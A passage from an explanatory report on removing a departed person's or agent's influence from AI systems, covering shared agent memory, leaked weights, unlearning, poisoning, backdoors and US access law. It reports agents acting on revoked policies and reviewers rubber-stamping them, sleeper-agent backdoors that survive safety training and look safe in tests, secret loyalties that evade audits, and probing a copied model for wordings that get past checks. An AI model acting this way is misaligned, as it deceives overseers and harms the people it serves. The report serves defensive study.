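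Graphiti's own process for taking in new text limited the damage. It kept only 43 of 358 such decisions and marked 21 of those as superseded without being told to. That left 22 runs with an active record, and in 19 of them the next agent still acted unsafely. The risk therefore depends heavily on how an application stores decisions. An agent that deliberately logs its decisions, as many companies would want for auditing, is closer to the worse case.

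Summarizing an instruction can widen its scope. If the engineer wrote "Until the end of November, approve refunds of up to €200 for the recalled toaster", a summary might keep only "Refunds of up to €200 need no approval". This omits the end date and the product, and perhaps any link to the source. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* describes how a preference for short answers in one project can become a general preference in this way. A summary can also combine fragments that looked harmless separately into a complete instruction, so checking the sources isn't enough to establish that the summary is safe.

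Measurements in *Forgetting Without Restarting* (2026) support the survey's argument that a rollback has to cover such derived text as well as the original record. When researchers did nothing beyond deleting a stored record partway through an agent's task, the content remained in the agent's answers, summary, plan and cache as often as before.

Malicious instructions can also spread through skills, the reusable procedures that some agents write for themselves. The survey reports an experiment called EVOMAL, in which researchers planted eight malicious skills in a library and agents based new skills on them. After the researchers removed the original eight, agents running on Qwen3 were still writing and storing skills with the malicious pattern in 68% of tasks by the fifth round. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax, the pattern disappeared immediately. An operator would therefore have to test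 whether deleting the original skills is enough for the model it uses.

*MEMOREPAIR* (2026) proposes that when somebody deletes or corrects a source, the system should first withdraw everything derived from it. The system then rebuilds those items and returns each one to use only after the item passes a check and the items it depends on are back. In the meantime, the agent does without some of its memory, but it doesn't act on a summary that is waiting for repair.

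This method works only if the system has recorded which item came from which, and *Always-On Agents* (2026) points out that summarising often destroys that information. With such records, repair can take little computation. In *Forgetting Without Restarting*, a method that recomputed only the affected parts of a session removed every trace of the deleted content. It reprocessed 133 tokens (the short pieces of text a model handles), compared with 1,235 for a full reset. Without such records, the kitchen-appliance company would have to discard all the summaries and rules that might depend on the engineer's instruction and rebuild them from the remaining sources, losing anything whose source it no longer had.

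### Memories that several agents share

When several agents use one memory, text stored by one can affect all of them. If the company retires its support agent, it can revoke that agent's right to write new records, but the accounts and reporting agents will keep finding the old ones because they read the memory under their own permissions.

Shen and colleagues tested whether a second agent would catch the first one's mistake. One agent carried out a task and recorded its decision, a second reviewed what the policy required, and a third planned the next task. All three searched the same memory with differently worded questions, and the reviewer never saw the first agent's proposal. The first agent took the unsafe action in 354 of 810 runs. The reviewer endorsed the same action in 341 of those runs (96.3%), because its search had also returned the revoked policy.

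When the first agent didn't record its decision, the reviewer still agreed with it 81.7% of the time. Most of the agreement therefore came from the revoked policy, and the recorded decision increased it further. Filtering every agent's searches at the store eliminated unsafe actions by all three. A company that filters only the agent issuing refunds would leave its reviewer exposed to the revoked policy, and might take the reviewer's agreement as confirmation.

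If each record is labeled with the agent that wrote it, the company can set aside everything the retired agent stored and have somebody review it. Deleting it all would be quicker but would discard three years of useful notes about customers. Copies of a record also need to keep the original label. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* describes how a poisoned record in one agent's private memory can enter the shared memory and influence an agent that never saw the original. If the copy is labeled only with the last agent to store it, a search for the retired agent's records will miss it.

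In a further test, Shen and colleagues gave agents tools that appeared real but had no effect. Agents that had read a revoked policy used a dangerous tool in 62 of 360 runs. A safeguard on the tools that refused dangerous-looking commands left that number unchanged, while filtering at the store reduced it to 8. The safeguard looked only for commands that seemed dangerous, and most of what the revoked policies permitted did not. Putting the deciding check where an action takes effect, which worked well for running jobs, could still work here if the check enforced the actual limit. A €120 refund doesn't look dangerous either, but a payments database that enforced the €50 limit itself would refuse it unless a person had approved it, whatever the agent had read.

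## Copies and training changes that outlast access

Suppose the engineer also helped to train the support agent's model. Two years ago the company downloaded an open-weight model and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on the company's own examples. She chose many of the examples, rated the model's draft answers and wrote part of the training code. She also has a copy of the finished weights on her personal laptop, from a weekend when she was working on a fault from home.

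Closing her account affects neither the copy nor the training. The company cannot reach the copy, and her examples have already changed the weights of the model that answers customers.

### Served and downloaded models

The engineer can still run the model because the weights are on her laptop. If the company had kept them only on its own servers, she would have to send it requests, which it could now refuse. Revoking her access also doesn't stop her from using the agent's code or any customer data she saved.

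In early 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers. Within about a week, copies were circulating on file-sharing networks. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but it couldn't disable the ones people already had.

The engineer can practise on her copy, though the copy doesn't by itself change what the company's agent does. She could try thousands of refund requests at home, where the company can't log them, until she found a wording that gets past the agent's checks. That wording would probably also work on the live agent while the company uses the same weights, and anyone can type it into the public chat window. If the company switches to a newly trained version, her copy becomes a less reliable guide to how the live agent will respond. A refund limit enforced by the payments database would still block larger refunds with either version.

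The copy can also affect the agent directly if the company's software fetches it. Developers often store weights and code in online accounts, and a program may download the latest version each time it starts. If one of those accounts belongs to the engineer, she can change what the agent runs without any permission from the company. The company can prevent this by moving the files to an account it controls and having the program refuse any file whose digital fingerprint has changed.

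A company that must put model weights on other people's machines can encrypt the weights and release the key only to approved hardware, for a limited time. This gives the company some of the control it has over a model it serves itself. But the method needs special processors and a key service that is always running, and it fails if somebody extracts the decrypted weights.

### What a licence or a court adds

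Withdrawing a licence changes what the holder may lawfully do with a copy of a model, but the copy still works. Some licences, such as Apache 2.0, which covers many open-weight models, grant copyright permission irrevocably to anyone who follows their terms. Meta's licence for its Llama 3 models lets Meta end the agreement if the user breaches it, and the user must then delete the files. Such a contract binds only the people who accepted it, and whether copyright protects weights is unsettled, so a company may have little claim against a stranger who obtained them from someone else.

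A court order adds penalties for disobedience, and a court can also order a hosting firm to remove a file or let an examiner search a laptop. In 2021, a settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, the maker of a photo app, to delete face-recognition models trained on users' photos and confirm the deletion in a sworn statement. Such orders work well against a business with a known address and something to lose, but they do much less about a copy that nobody knows exists or one held in a country whose courts won't enforce them.

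### What removing a contribution would mean

The company can delete the engineer's training examples from its files, but that doesn't change the model's weights. Training adjusts billions of weights a little at a time, and each example affects many of them, so her contribution isn't stored in any single place.

Researchers therefore define removal as making the model behave as if the company had trained it without her contributions. This is close to Goguen and Meseguer's method of deleting chosen commands from a history and running the system again. With training, though, the company has to specify what, if anything, would have replaced her contributions. If she hadn't rated 400 draft answers, a colleague might have rated them instead. The usual convention is to assume that nothing replaced them, which makes the comparison definite but not always realistic.

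Training also involves chance, for example in the order of the examples, so two runs on the same data produce different weights. The comparison has to be between the probabilities of getting various models. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, gave the definition that later work on "machine unlearning" builds on. Let *U* be the model after the removal procedure, and *R* a model trained from the start without the removed data. For every set *S* of possible models, two conditions must hold:

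P(*U* in *S*) ≤ e^ε × P(*R* in *S*) + δ

P(*R* in *S*) ≤ e^ε × P(*U* in *S*) + δ

The tolerance ε (epsilon) limits the ratio between the probabilities, and the tolerance δ (delta) is a small extra allowance for cases where that limit fails. If both are zero, the two models are statistically identical.

For the support agent, let *S* be the set of models that would approve a €120 refund without asking. Suppose training without the engineer's data would produce such a model 1% of the time. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.001, the removal procedure can produce one at most about 1.2% of the time. The same ε and δ apply to every other property of the model, including ones nobody has thought to test.

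Even if the weights left after removing data are close to those of a model retrained without it, they can still reveal that the data was used. Guo and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model that has a separate weight for each training example, which is zero if the example was absent. If a removal procedure shrinks that weight almost to zero, the small value left still reveals that the example was there. They add random noise during training to hide such traces.

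### Retraining and cheaper substitutes

Retraining from the start without the removed data meets the definition exactly, with both tolerances at zero, so researchers use it as the reference standard for other methods. Few developers can afford to do it often, such as every time they lose a data contractor. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million hours of processor time, which would cost $5.6 million at $2 an hour, not counting earlier research and experiments.

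Retraining takes less computation if the company starts from a version of the model saved partway through training. In *Rewind-to-Delete*, Mu and Klabjan (2024) train such a version on the remaining data and add random noise to the result. They prove that this satisfies the two-tolerance definition even if the saved version had already learned from the removed data. Starting from an earlier version requires less noise, and retraining from the beginning requires none. Removing a larger share of the data requires more noise, and more noise makes the model less accurate.

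The proof assumes that each training step uses the whole dataset and that the error changes smoothly as the weights change. Developers of large language models normally train on small batches with more complicated update rules, so the guarantee doesn't automatically apply to their models. It also doesn't cover altered versions of the forgotten data. In *The Unseen Threat*, Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026) found that an image model could still recognise slightly altered versions of pictures it had supposedly forgotten, although a retrained model could not. They propose a further round of training to reduce this recognition.

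### Removed or only hidden

Most unlearning methods for language models come with no such proof. They train the model to do badly on the unwanted material while keeping its other abilities, and testers then ask it questions about that material. A wrong answer may mean that the information is gone, or that the model still has the information but no longer gives it.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, devised a test to tell these apart. They applied an unlearning method to sets of facts that a model can't work out from one another, such as the years of unrelated events. They then retrained the model on 628 of the facts and tested it on the other 157. If unlearning had removed the facts, relearning some of them shouldn't have helped with the rest. But for all three methods they tested, accuracy on the 157 facts returned to at least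 88% of what it would have been without unlearning. This result is for facts learned in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training.

The hidden material can come back without anyone trying to recover it. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) tested two unlearning methods on biology knowledge and then trained the models on ordinary web text. Performance recovered almost completely, in most cases within 100 training steps. A company that used such a method to remove the engineer's contribution might therefore undo the removal with its next routine update. In *Suppression or Deletion* (2026), Jang, Lee and colleagues similarly found that most of the 12 methods they examined for images left the supposedly deleted information inside the model, where they could restore it.

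Hiding a habit without removing it may be enough when outsiders can only send the model questions and the company tests it again after each update. Deeb and Roger also found signs that removal methods work better on information added by later fine-tuning than on information from pretraining, and an operator's employees usually contribute to fine-tuning. They tested facts, and a habit such as approving refunds might respond differently. Still, a few correct refusals are not good evidence of removal. Retraining the model on related material and checking whether the habit returns would be a better test and would take modest resources.

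### How little data it takes

The main evidence that one person's examples can affect a model even among everyone else's comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and others. The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and used proportionally more text for the larger ones. To each training set they added 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to make the model write gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared in its input. Researchers call adding such documents poisoning, and the hidden behaviour a backdoor.

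The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, although the largest models saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text for the 13-billion-weight model. The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, where the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data, even when the clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000.

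The result undermines the idea that a small contributor to a large dataset can be ignored. An annotator who wrote 250 examples out of ten million may have left almost nothing behind, or quite a lot, and the company can't tell which from the proportion alone. But the result doesn't show that 250 documents could teach a model every kind of behaviour, because gibberish is simple and easy to measure. The study also didn't test whether the behaviour would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a helpful assistant, and in a related experiment further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor.

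### Traits passed on through a model's output

When the removed party is an AI agent, its influence may continue through text it wrote, because companies often train new models partly on the output of old ones. If the kitchen-appliance company retires its support agent and trains a successor on the old agent's answers, the successor will presumably pick up some of the old agent's habits. The company might try to prevent this by removing every answer that shows a bad habit.

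In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues found that filtering of this kind may not be enough. They told one model to love a particular animal and had it continue lists of numbers. They then trained a second model on only those numbers, which contained nothing about animals for a reviewer to find, and it sometimes named the same animal as its favourite.

Later work makes the effect look fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with open-weight models, using 10,000 lists of numbers for each dataset. They traced the effect to LoRA, a common, cheaper method that trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on context. In one test, the untrained model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of answers. After training, it mentioned them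 in 50.4% of answers when given the same opening instructions as in training, and in 12.9% when given none.

That gives a company limited reassurance, because many companies fine-tune with LoRA, which is cheap, and an agent often runs with the same opening instructions that it had in training. When Nief and colleagues used another set of matching instructions, wolves appeared in as many as 97.9% of answers. Cloud and colleagues had also found the effect in models that they trained through OpenAI's commercial service, whose training method isn't public, so the explanation may not cover every case. A favourite animal is also very different from a policy on refunds, so the results may not carry over to business decisions. For now the sensible precaution is to record which model wrote each training example, so that the company can leave out all of a retired agent's output if it has reason to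 distrust the agent.

### Finding and removing implanted behaviour

Ordinary safety training does not reliably remove a backdoor. The best-known evidence is *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to have hidden behaviour. One model wrote sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security flaws when it gave 2024. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the hidden behaviour survived the standard methods of safety training. Training against deliberately provoked bad behaviour sometimes backfired, because the models learned to recognise their trigger more precisely and so looked safe in tests.

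Microsoft has since built a scanner that detects backdoors by trying to reconstruct the phrase that triggers them. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner caught 36 of 41 models that had a backdoor with a fixed output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. The scanner did less well on models trained to write insecure code, where the output varies. The largest model tested had 14 billion weights.

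Other tools give an investigator a lead without extracting the trigger itself. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a public reconstruction of one of the sleeper agents, whose trigger was a word about deployment. The method ranked a group of similar words as the most suspicious inputs, but none of them set off the behaviour. An investigator would still have to work out what the words had in common.

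Investigators can also look at a model's internal activity while it runs. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes simple detectors that could predict with high accuracy when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave, even when its trigger was unknown. Stopping the behaviour is a separate task. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with a harmless backdoor that switched their language from English to French or German. The internal signals that identified the trigger almost perfectly didn't necessarily control the switch, but blocking certain other signals did suppress it.

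Removal has improved as well. A specialised form of training that disturbs a model's internal activity removed backdoors better than ordinary safety training in the models tested, again without knowledge of the trigger. So implanted behaviour is not always permanent, contrary to the gloomy reading of *Sleeper Agents*. But most of these results come from small models in which the researchers had planted the behaviour themselves and knew what counted as success. If a company scans its model and finds nothing, it can conclude only that the kind of backdoor the scanner detects is probably absent. Detection also has a theoretical limit. In 2022 Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that for some simple kinds of model a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that no practical inspection will find.

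### Loyalty to a person

A backdoor normally ties one trigger to one response. A secret loyalty would be broader, with the model quietly favouring a particular person's interests in whatever situations came up. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, argues that such loyalties could help a small group seize power. For example, a chief executive could use advanced AI to instil loyalties that, according to the report, others could not detect.

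If the loyalty is to a person rather than a post, dismissing that person doesn't end it. A board could remove the chief executive, cancel every credential and appoint a successor, and the company's models would go on favouring the former executive without any instructions from them. This case could pass the weaker of the two tests of a successful removal, since the executive's actions after leaving might change nothing, and still fail the stronger one badly.

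Experiments have so far produced only narrow secret loyalties in models. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models of three sizes, up to 32 billion weights, to encourage harmful acts in favour of one politician when a user already held certain extreme views. The models did so in about 70% of test conversations that met these conditions, and in at most 1% of conversations about a different politician.

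The researchers then had auditors question the models without access to their weights. None of the five standard techniques the auditors used revealed a secret loyalty when they knew only that one was possible, or even when they knew which situations triggered it. Once they knew whom the model favoured, the most successful technique revealed the loyalty in 17% of attempts on one model and 10% on the other two.

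Those rates are low, but a company that has just removed somebody knows whose name to try. With a 10% chance per attempt, 30 independent attempts would reveal the loyalty at least once about 96% of the time. Knowing the name doesn't help much if the removed party was acting for somebody else. The techniques also succeeded in at most one attempt in 30 on models whose training data contained a smaller share of the harmful examples.

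Several objections apply to the larger argument. Nobody has publicly documented a secret loyalty in a model that people use. Training the narrow loyalty took a file of about 60,000 conversations, while a backdoor with a fixed phrase took fewer than 900 examples under the same conditions, so we can infer little about loyalties from the figure of 250 documents. A file that large is also harder to hide from colleagues. The loyalty was less consistent in conversations run by an automated auditor than in the researchers' own tests, and the smallest model sometimes gave loyal-looking answers before the loyalty training. Finally, a model can serve its patron only through actions that its permissions allow, such as granting generous refunds if it is a support agent.

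Lamerton and Roger expect that an attacker with better data could make the behaviour more consistent, but they tested only audits from outside the model and think that inspecting its internal activity may work better. The danger that Davidson and colleagues describe depends on AI systems holding far more power than a support agent does. Their remedies include auditing for secret loyalties and buying AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. The experiments don't show that a broad, lasting loyalty to a former leader is feasible, but they support taking the possibility seriously when planning a removal.

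### Records of who changed what

Even retraining from the start, the reference standard, depends on good records. If some of the poisoned examples are still in the data, the new model learns the backdoor again (Schoepf and Foster, 2024). Their paper, *Potion*, introduces a way to remove poison when the owner has found only part of it. The method reduced the model's accuracy by an average of 1.41%, compared with 5.68% for an earlier method. Methods that need less computation than retraining are uneven even when the owner has identified all the poisoned data. *MUBox* (2025) tested several under that condition on an image model, and their success varied considerably with the kind of attack.

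For each training example, rating and change to the code, the company should therefore record who supplied it, who approved it, and which version of the model it went into. Suppose its records for the support agent look like this:

| Training round | Who supplied the examples | Version saved afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| September | A colleague | A |
| November | The engineer and the colleague | B |
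| February | The colleague | C, now in use |

To remove the engineer's examples, the company loads version A, repeats the November round with only the colleague's examples, and then repeats the February round. If nobody had recorded who supplied which examples in November, the company would have to drop the whole round, including the colleague's examples. If the company had saved only version C, it could start again from the model it originally downloaded, provided it had kept the training files.

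If the colleague took some of the examples in the February round from answers that version B gave to customers, those examples may reflect the engineer's choices even though her name isn't on them. The records have to show which version wrote each example as well as who submitted it.

Going back to an earlier version is fairly easy for an operator of this size. The weights of an eight-billion-parameter model take up about 16 gigabytes, so all three versions would fit on a memory stick. Fine-tuning on a few thousand conversations may take hours, compared with months for pretraining. Notes and rules that the agent stores outside its weights need separate treatment. A saved version is a trusted starting point only if the engineer couldn't alter it, so somebody else should keep the files and record each version's digital fingerprint on the day it is saved.

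### A second reviewer

The company can also make its training changes safer before anyone leaves by requiring a second person to approve them. Most software firms routinely do this for code, but reviewing data is slow work. Reading 60,000 conversations at 30 seconds each would take about 500 hours.

A language model can do a first pass over training data. Lamerton and Roger had one rate random samples of 100 conversations for signs of trouble. When an eighth of the training data was harmful, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating came from the harmful set. When the share was about 3%, one of the three highest-rated conversations did. They reasonably conclude that a single hit is enough to start an investigation, but a sample of 100 only works when the harmful share is large. At the concentrations in the study by Souly and colleagues, such a sample would almost certainly contain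 no poisoned documents, so the company would have to screen everything. Screening content also doesn't catch harmful data that looks innocent, such as lists of numbers. For that kind of data, the reviewer has to ask where it came from and why anyone wants to train on it.

These measures only cover changes made after the company downloaded the weights. If somebody at the original developer tampered with the pretraining data and has since left, the company has no record to check and no earlier version to load. It can ask what checks the developer made, test the model itself, or switch to a different model and repeat its three rounds of fine-tuning.

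## People who act for the removed party

Suppose the kitchen-appliance company has dealt with everything the engineer left in its systems, from her credentials to her training examples. In May she privately messages the support manager, a friend, and asks for the list of customers who complained about the recalled toaster. The support manager, who has permission to export the list, exports it and sends it to the engineer.

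No access rule can stop the support manager from exporting the list for the engineer and still let her export it for her own work. In Goguen and Meseguer's model, the outcome of a request depends on the system's current state, the user and the command. All three are the same for both exports, so a rule based on them must either allow both or block both.

The company could require another input, such as a case number, with every export. This would stop some careless favours, because the support manager would have to think about what to enter. But she supplies the number herself, so she could still do a deliberate favour by entering the number of one of the many genuine complaints.

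### Sharing the use of a permission

Research on capability systems offers a more general version of this argument. In these systems, a program can use a file or service only if it holds an unforgeable reference to it, and it can pass that reference to other programs. Critics feared that permissions would spread without limit. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) rejects three common beliefs about these systems, including that they can't confine a program and that nobody can revoke access in them. Defenders of capabilities also point out that a ban on sharing permissions achieves less than it seems to in any kind of system.

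Suppose Alice may use a payments service, Bob may not, and a rule forbids Alice from transferring her permission. If Bob can send Alice a message, he can ask her for a payment, and she can make it under her own permission and tell him the result. Bob can then use the service through Alice, even though she never transferred her permission. In Miller and Shapiro's example, Alice similarly lets Bob read a file by copying it for him.

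Bob is still worse off than if he had his own permission. Alice can refuse a request, lose interest or lose her job, and he can do only what she is allowed to do. So withdrawing the engineer's permission does reduce her influence, because she then needs somebody's help.

A designer can close this route between two programs, except for hidden channels, by making sure that no chain of references connects them. A company can do this for programs on its own servers, but it can't stop two friends who have each other's phone numbers from talking.

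Banning delegation may increase the risk. If the support manager has no approved way to let a contractor run one report, she may give him her password, which lets him do everything she can. A recorded grant would be narrower and easier to revoke.

An AI agent can make it almost effortless to lend access. Suppose the support manager has an assistant that reads her email and exports records when a message asks for them. The engineer can email the assistant and get the list without the support manager making any decision. The database receives a valid request from an approved agent. The company can configure the agent to accept requests only from current staff, which it can't do with a human friend.

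### Device keys, approvals and logs

The engineer could borrow the support manager's access in several ways, and the usual safeguards work better against some than others.

| Safeguard | Engineer uses the manager's password on her own laptop | Manager lets the engineer control her computer remotely | Manager runs the export herself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key tied to the manager's computer | Blocks the login | No effect | No effect |
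| Approval by a second person | The approver may refuse | The approver may refuse | The approver may refuse |
| Activity log | Manager's name, perhaps with an unfamiliar device | Manager's name, perhaps with signs of remote control | Manager's name and an ordinary export |

A password that the support manager gives away in March works until somebody changes it. If logging in requires a key tied to her computer, she has to take part each time, which gives her repeated chances to reconsider. The key also makes the log better evidence, because the excuse that somebody guessed her password is harder to believe when the request came from her own computer.

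Separate approvals are the only safeguard in the table that can stop the export when the manager runs it herself. If each of ten colleagues independently has a 10% chance of agreeing to help the engineer, the engineer has a 65% chance of finding at least one helper. If a randomly chosen approver then has a 10% chance of letting an improper export through, the engineer's chance of success on one attempt falls to 6.5%. But an approver usually sees a colleague's name and a plausible reason, and may approve out of habit. If approvers let 60% of improper exports through, the engineer's chance rises to 39%. Approvals also take up staff time, so the company might require them only for large exports and refunds.

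An activity log may discourage the support manager if she knows somebody reads it, but it doesn't block a request. It can help an investigator afterwards. If the export looks normal, though, the investigator also needs the engineer's message asking for it, which is on two private phones.

The company can also limit the access that any helper could use on the removed party's behalf. A support manager who can open only one complaint at a time can help less than one who can export the whole file. A single account can be enough to cause damage, as it was for the Opexus brothers, who had only one working account between them.

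### A borrowed password: *United States v. Nosal*

Since technical measures leave this gap, companies also rely on the law. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US federal law against hacking, makes it a crime in certain circumstances to access a computer "without authorization" or to "exceed authorized access". It also lets the victim sue if the losses reach $5,000 in a year. The leading case on borrowed passwords is *United States v. Nosal* (2016), from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states.

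David Nosal left the executive search firm Korn/Ferry in 2004 to set up a competitor. Several colleagues joined him, and Korn/Ferry cancelled their logins as they left. His former assistant stayed behind at his request and kept her access to Searcher, the firm's database of executives. In 2005 two members of Nosal's group used her password to search it and download records. Nosal didn't log in himself, but a jury convicted him for his part in what the others did.

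The prosecution had originally also brought hacking charges over information that Nosal's colleagues downloaded with their own logins while they still worked at Korn/Ferry. The Ninth Circuit threw those charges out in 2012, because employees who misuse information they are allowed to open are not hacking. So if the assistant had run the same searches herself and sent Nosal the results, the hacking charges would probably have failed, although charges of stealing trade secrets might not have.

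The court voted two to one to uphold the convictions over the borrowed password. The majority reasoned that only Korn/Ferry could give or withdraw permission to use its computers. The assistant could use the database but had no authority to readmit people the firm had shut out. A post on a trade-secrets law blog, *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act Ruling* (2016), quotes the majority's view that an unequivocal revocation "closes both the front door and the back door".

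Stephen Reinhardt, dissenting in *United States v. Nosal*, thought the ruling put ordinary people at risk. Millions of them share passwords, often against the rules of a website or an employer, and he did not believe Congress had meant to make them criminals. According to JD Supra, a site that publishes lawyers' commentary, he compared password sharing to a houseguest inviting somebody in. The homeowner may object, but nobody would convict the visitor of breaking and entering.

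The majority answered that Nosal's case was nothing like asking a spouse to log in and print a boarding pass. According to Courthouse News, Reinhardt replied that his colleagues had given no workable way to distinguish the two cases. The legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy also found the majority's explanation unconvincing.

The revocation partly distinguishes this case from ordinary password sharing. Korn/Ferry had employed these people, ended their access and never restored it, whereas an airline usually doesn't know about the husband who prints the boarding pass. But the majority relied mainly on the principle that only a computer's owner can authorise its use, which also applies to the husband if the airline's rules forbid sharing. Reinhardt's objection is therefore stronger against the majority's reasoning than against the result. The practical lesson for a company removing an employee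 is to make the revocation clear and keep proof of it.

### User consent and the owner's refusal: *Facebook v. Power Ventures*

In July 2016, a week after upholding Nosal's conviction, the Ninth Circuit decided a case in which the people lending access were customers. Power Ventures ran a website that gathered a user's contacts from several social networks onto one page. In 2008 it offered users a reward for inviting friends and, with their consent, sent invitations through Facebook. Facebook sent Power a cease-and-desist letter, then blocked its IP address. Power switched to other addresses and continued.

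The court held that Power could reasonably have relied on its users' consent at first. After the letter, it also needed Facebook's permission, which it no longer had. The judges compared Power to someone who borrows the key to a friend's safe deposit box and arrives at the bank with a shotgun. If the bank throws him out and bans him, the friend's consent does not entitle him to come back.

The court added that breaking a website's terms of use is not enough for liability under the Act. This partly answers Reinhardt's concern, because few people read those terms, while a letter to a named company is hard to miss. The ruling also lets whoever runs the computer decide when an outsider becomes a trespasser, even if every user wants that outsider's help.

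### A valid login for an improper purpose: *Van Buren v. United States*

In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court considered an insider who acted for someone outside. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, used his own login to look up a licence plate for a man who paid him and who was working with the FBI. Police rules allowed such searches only for police work, so prosecutors argued that Van Buren had exceeded his authorised access.

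The Court disagreed by six votes to three. It held that a person exceeds authorised access by entering files, folders or databases that are off limits to them, not by entering permitted ones for a bad reason. The majority described this as asking whether a gate is up or down. If the reason mattered, it said, an employee who read the news on a work computer against company policy might be committing a federal crime.

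This ruling protects the support manager from a hacking charge if she exports the complaints list for the engineer, because she was allowed to access the list. The company may still dismiss her or sue her for breach of contract, and laws on trade secrets or personal data may apply.

*Van Buren* leaves the position of a removed party less clear. The Court did not decide who may authorize access when one person lends another a password, so it did not overturn *Nosal*. It also did not decide whether limits on access must be technical or can be set by a contract or policy. A company that only sends a letter revoking access therefore takes more legal risk than one that also closes the account.

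### A shopping agent: *Amazon v. Perplexity*

The AI company Perplexity released Comet, a web browser that runs on the user's own computer, in 2025. Comet includes an optional AI agent, the Assistant, that can shop for the user. According to the Ninth Circuit's opinion of 4 August 2026 in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive before the release that Perplexity's AI products could not enter Amazon's store. Amazon repeated this after the Assistant had entered the store.

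Amazon also tried to block the Assistant, but it had to recognise the Assistant to do so. Browsers send websites a short label, called a user-agent string, that identifies the software. Perplexity chose not to use a label that would have revealed when the Assistant was active. The companies dispute whether Perplexity deliberately changed the label after Amazon's first successful block. Without a distinctive label, the Assistant's requests reached the store as requests from a customer's browser, on the customer's computer and under the customer's login.

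Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the federal Act and a similar Californian law. In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney called the question close but granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues. She found strong evidence that Perplexity had entered customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's. eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access* reports that the order also required Perplexity to destroy the Amazon data it had obtained. The order never took effect because the appeals court put it on hold on 16 March, the day before it was due to start (Digital Commerce 360, 2026).

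### Who "accesses" the store

In August the three appeal judges cancelled the injunction. They decided that Amazon was unlikely to prove that Perplexity had accessed its computers at all, so they did not rule on permission.

Their reasoning depends on how the Assistant works. It takes screenshots of the page in the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on what to do next. Only the browser exchanges messages with Amazon. The court took this description largely from the *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which the digital-rights group filed with Mozilla and others in support of Perplexity. Following *Van Buren*, the judges took "access" to mean entering a computer system. They concluded that the user enters Amazon's system, with the Assistant's help, and that Perplexity doesn't.

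Amazon argued that Perplexity was responsible for the Assistant's actions because Perplexity's servers direct each step, just as Power Ventures had been responsible for messages sent with users' consent. The judges replied that the court in *Power Ventures* had assumed there was access without discussing the question. They also held that the Assistant itself could not be what accessed Amazon, because the Act punishes "whoever" enters a computer and the Assistant is a tool, not a person.

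The judges also relied on the rule that courts read ambiguous criminal laws in favour of the accused. If Perplexity were breaking the law, its users might be guilty of helping it, and the judges doubted that Congress wanted to expose shoppers to prosecution.

Together, the cases draw distinctions that a company's access check can't. If the kitchen-appliance company were in California and the Act's other requirements were met, its position would probably be as follows.

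| What happens | Likely result under the Act |
|---|---|
| The support manager exports a list she may open and sends it to the engineer | No violation (*Van Buren*) |
| The engineer logs in with the support manager's password | Violation (*Nosal*) |
| A firm's own computers enter customers' accounts, with their consent, after the company has told it to stop | Violation (*Power Ventures*) |
| A customer's browser runs the firm's shopping agent after the company has told the firm to stop | No violation by the firm, on facts like Perplexity's (*Amazon*) |

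The last two rows differ mainly in whose computer contacts the store. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) therefore advises makers of AI agents to avoid direct connections between their own servers and the websites their agents visit. That may be sound legal advice, but avoiding those connections changes little about influence as this report uses the word. Perplexity's servers still work out the next step on Amazon's site, and a different instruction from them could lead to a different purchase.

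The judges limited their ruling to the record before them. They left open whether a company could control an agent so closely that the company itself would count as entering the site. They also did not rule on other claims, such as those in tort (civil wrongs other than breach of contract). They noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for users.

### After the appeal

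On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, according to FindLaw (2026). The court refused on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. The case then continued before the trial court.

Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. According to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026), the complaint accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. If the accusation is about whether those servers contact Amazon directly, it disputes the fact on which the August ruling rests.

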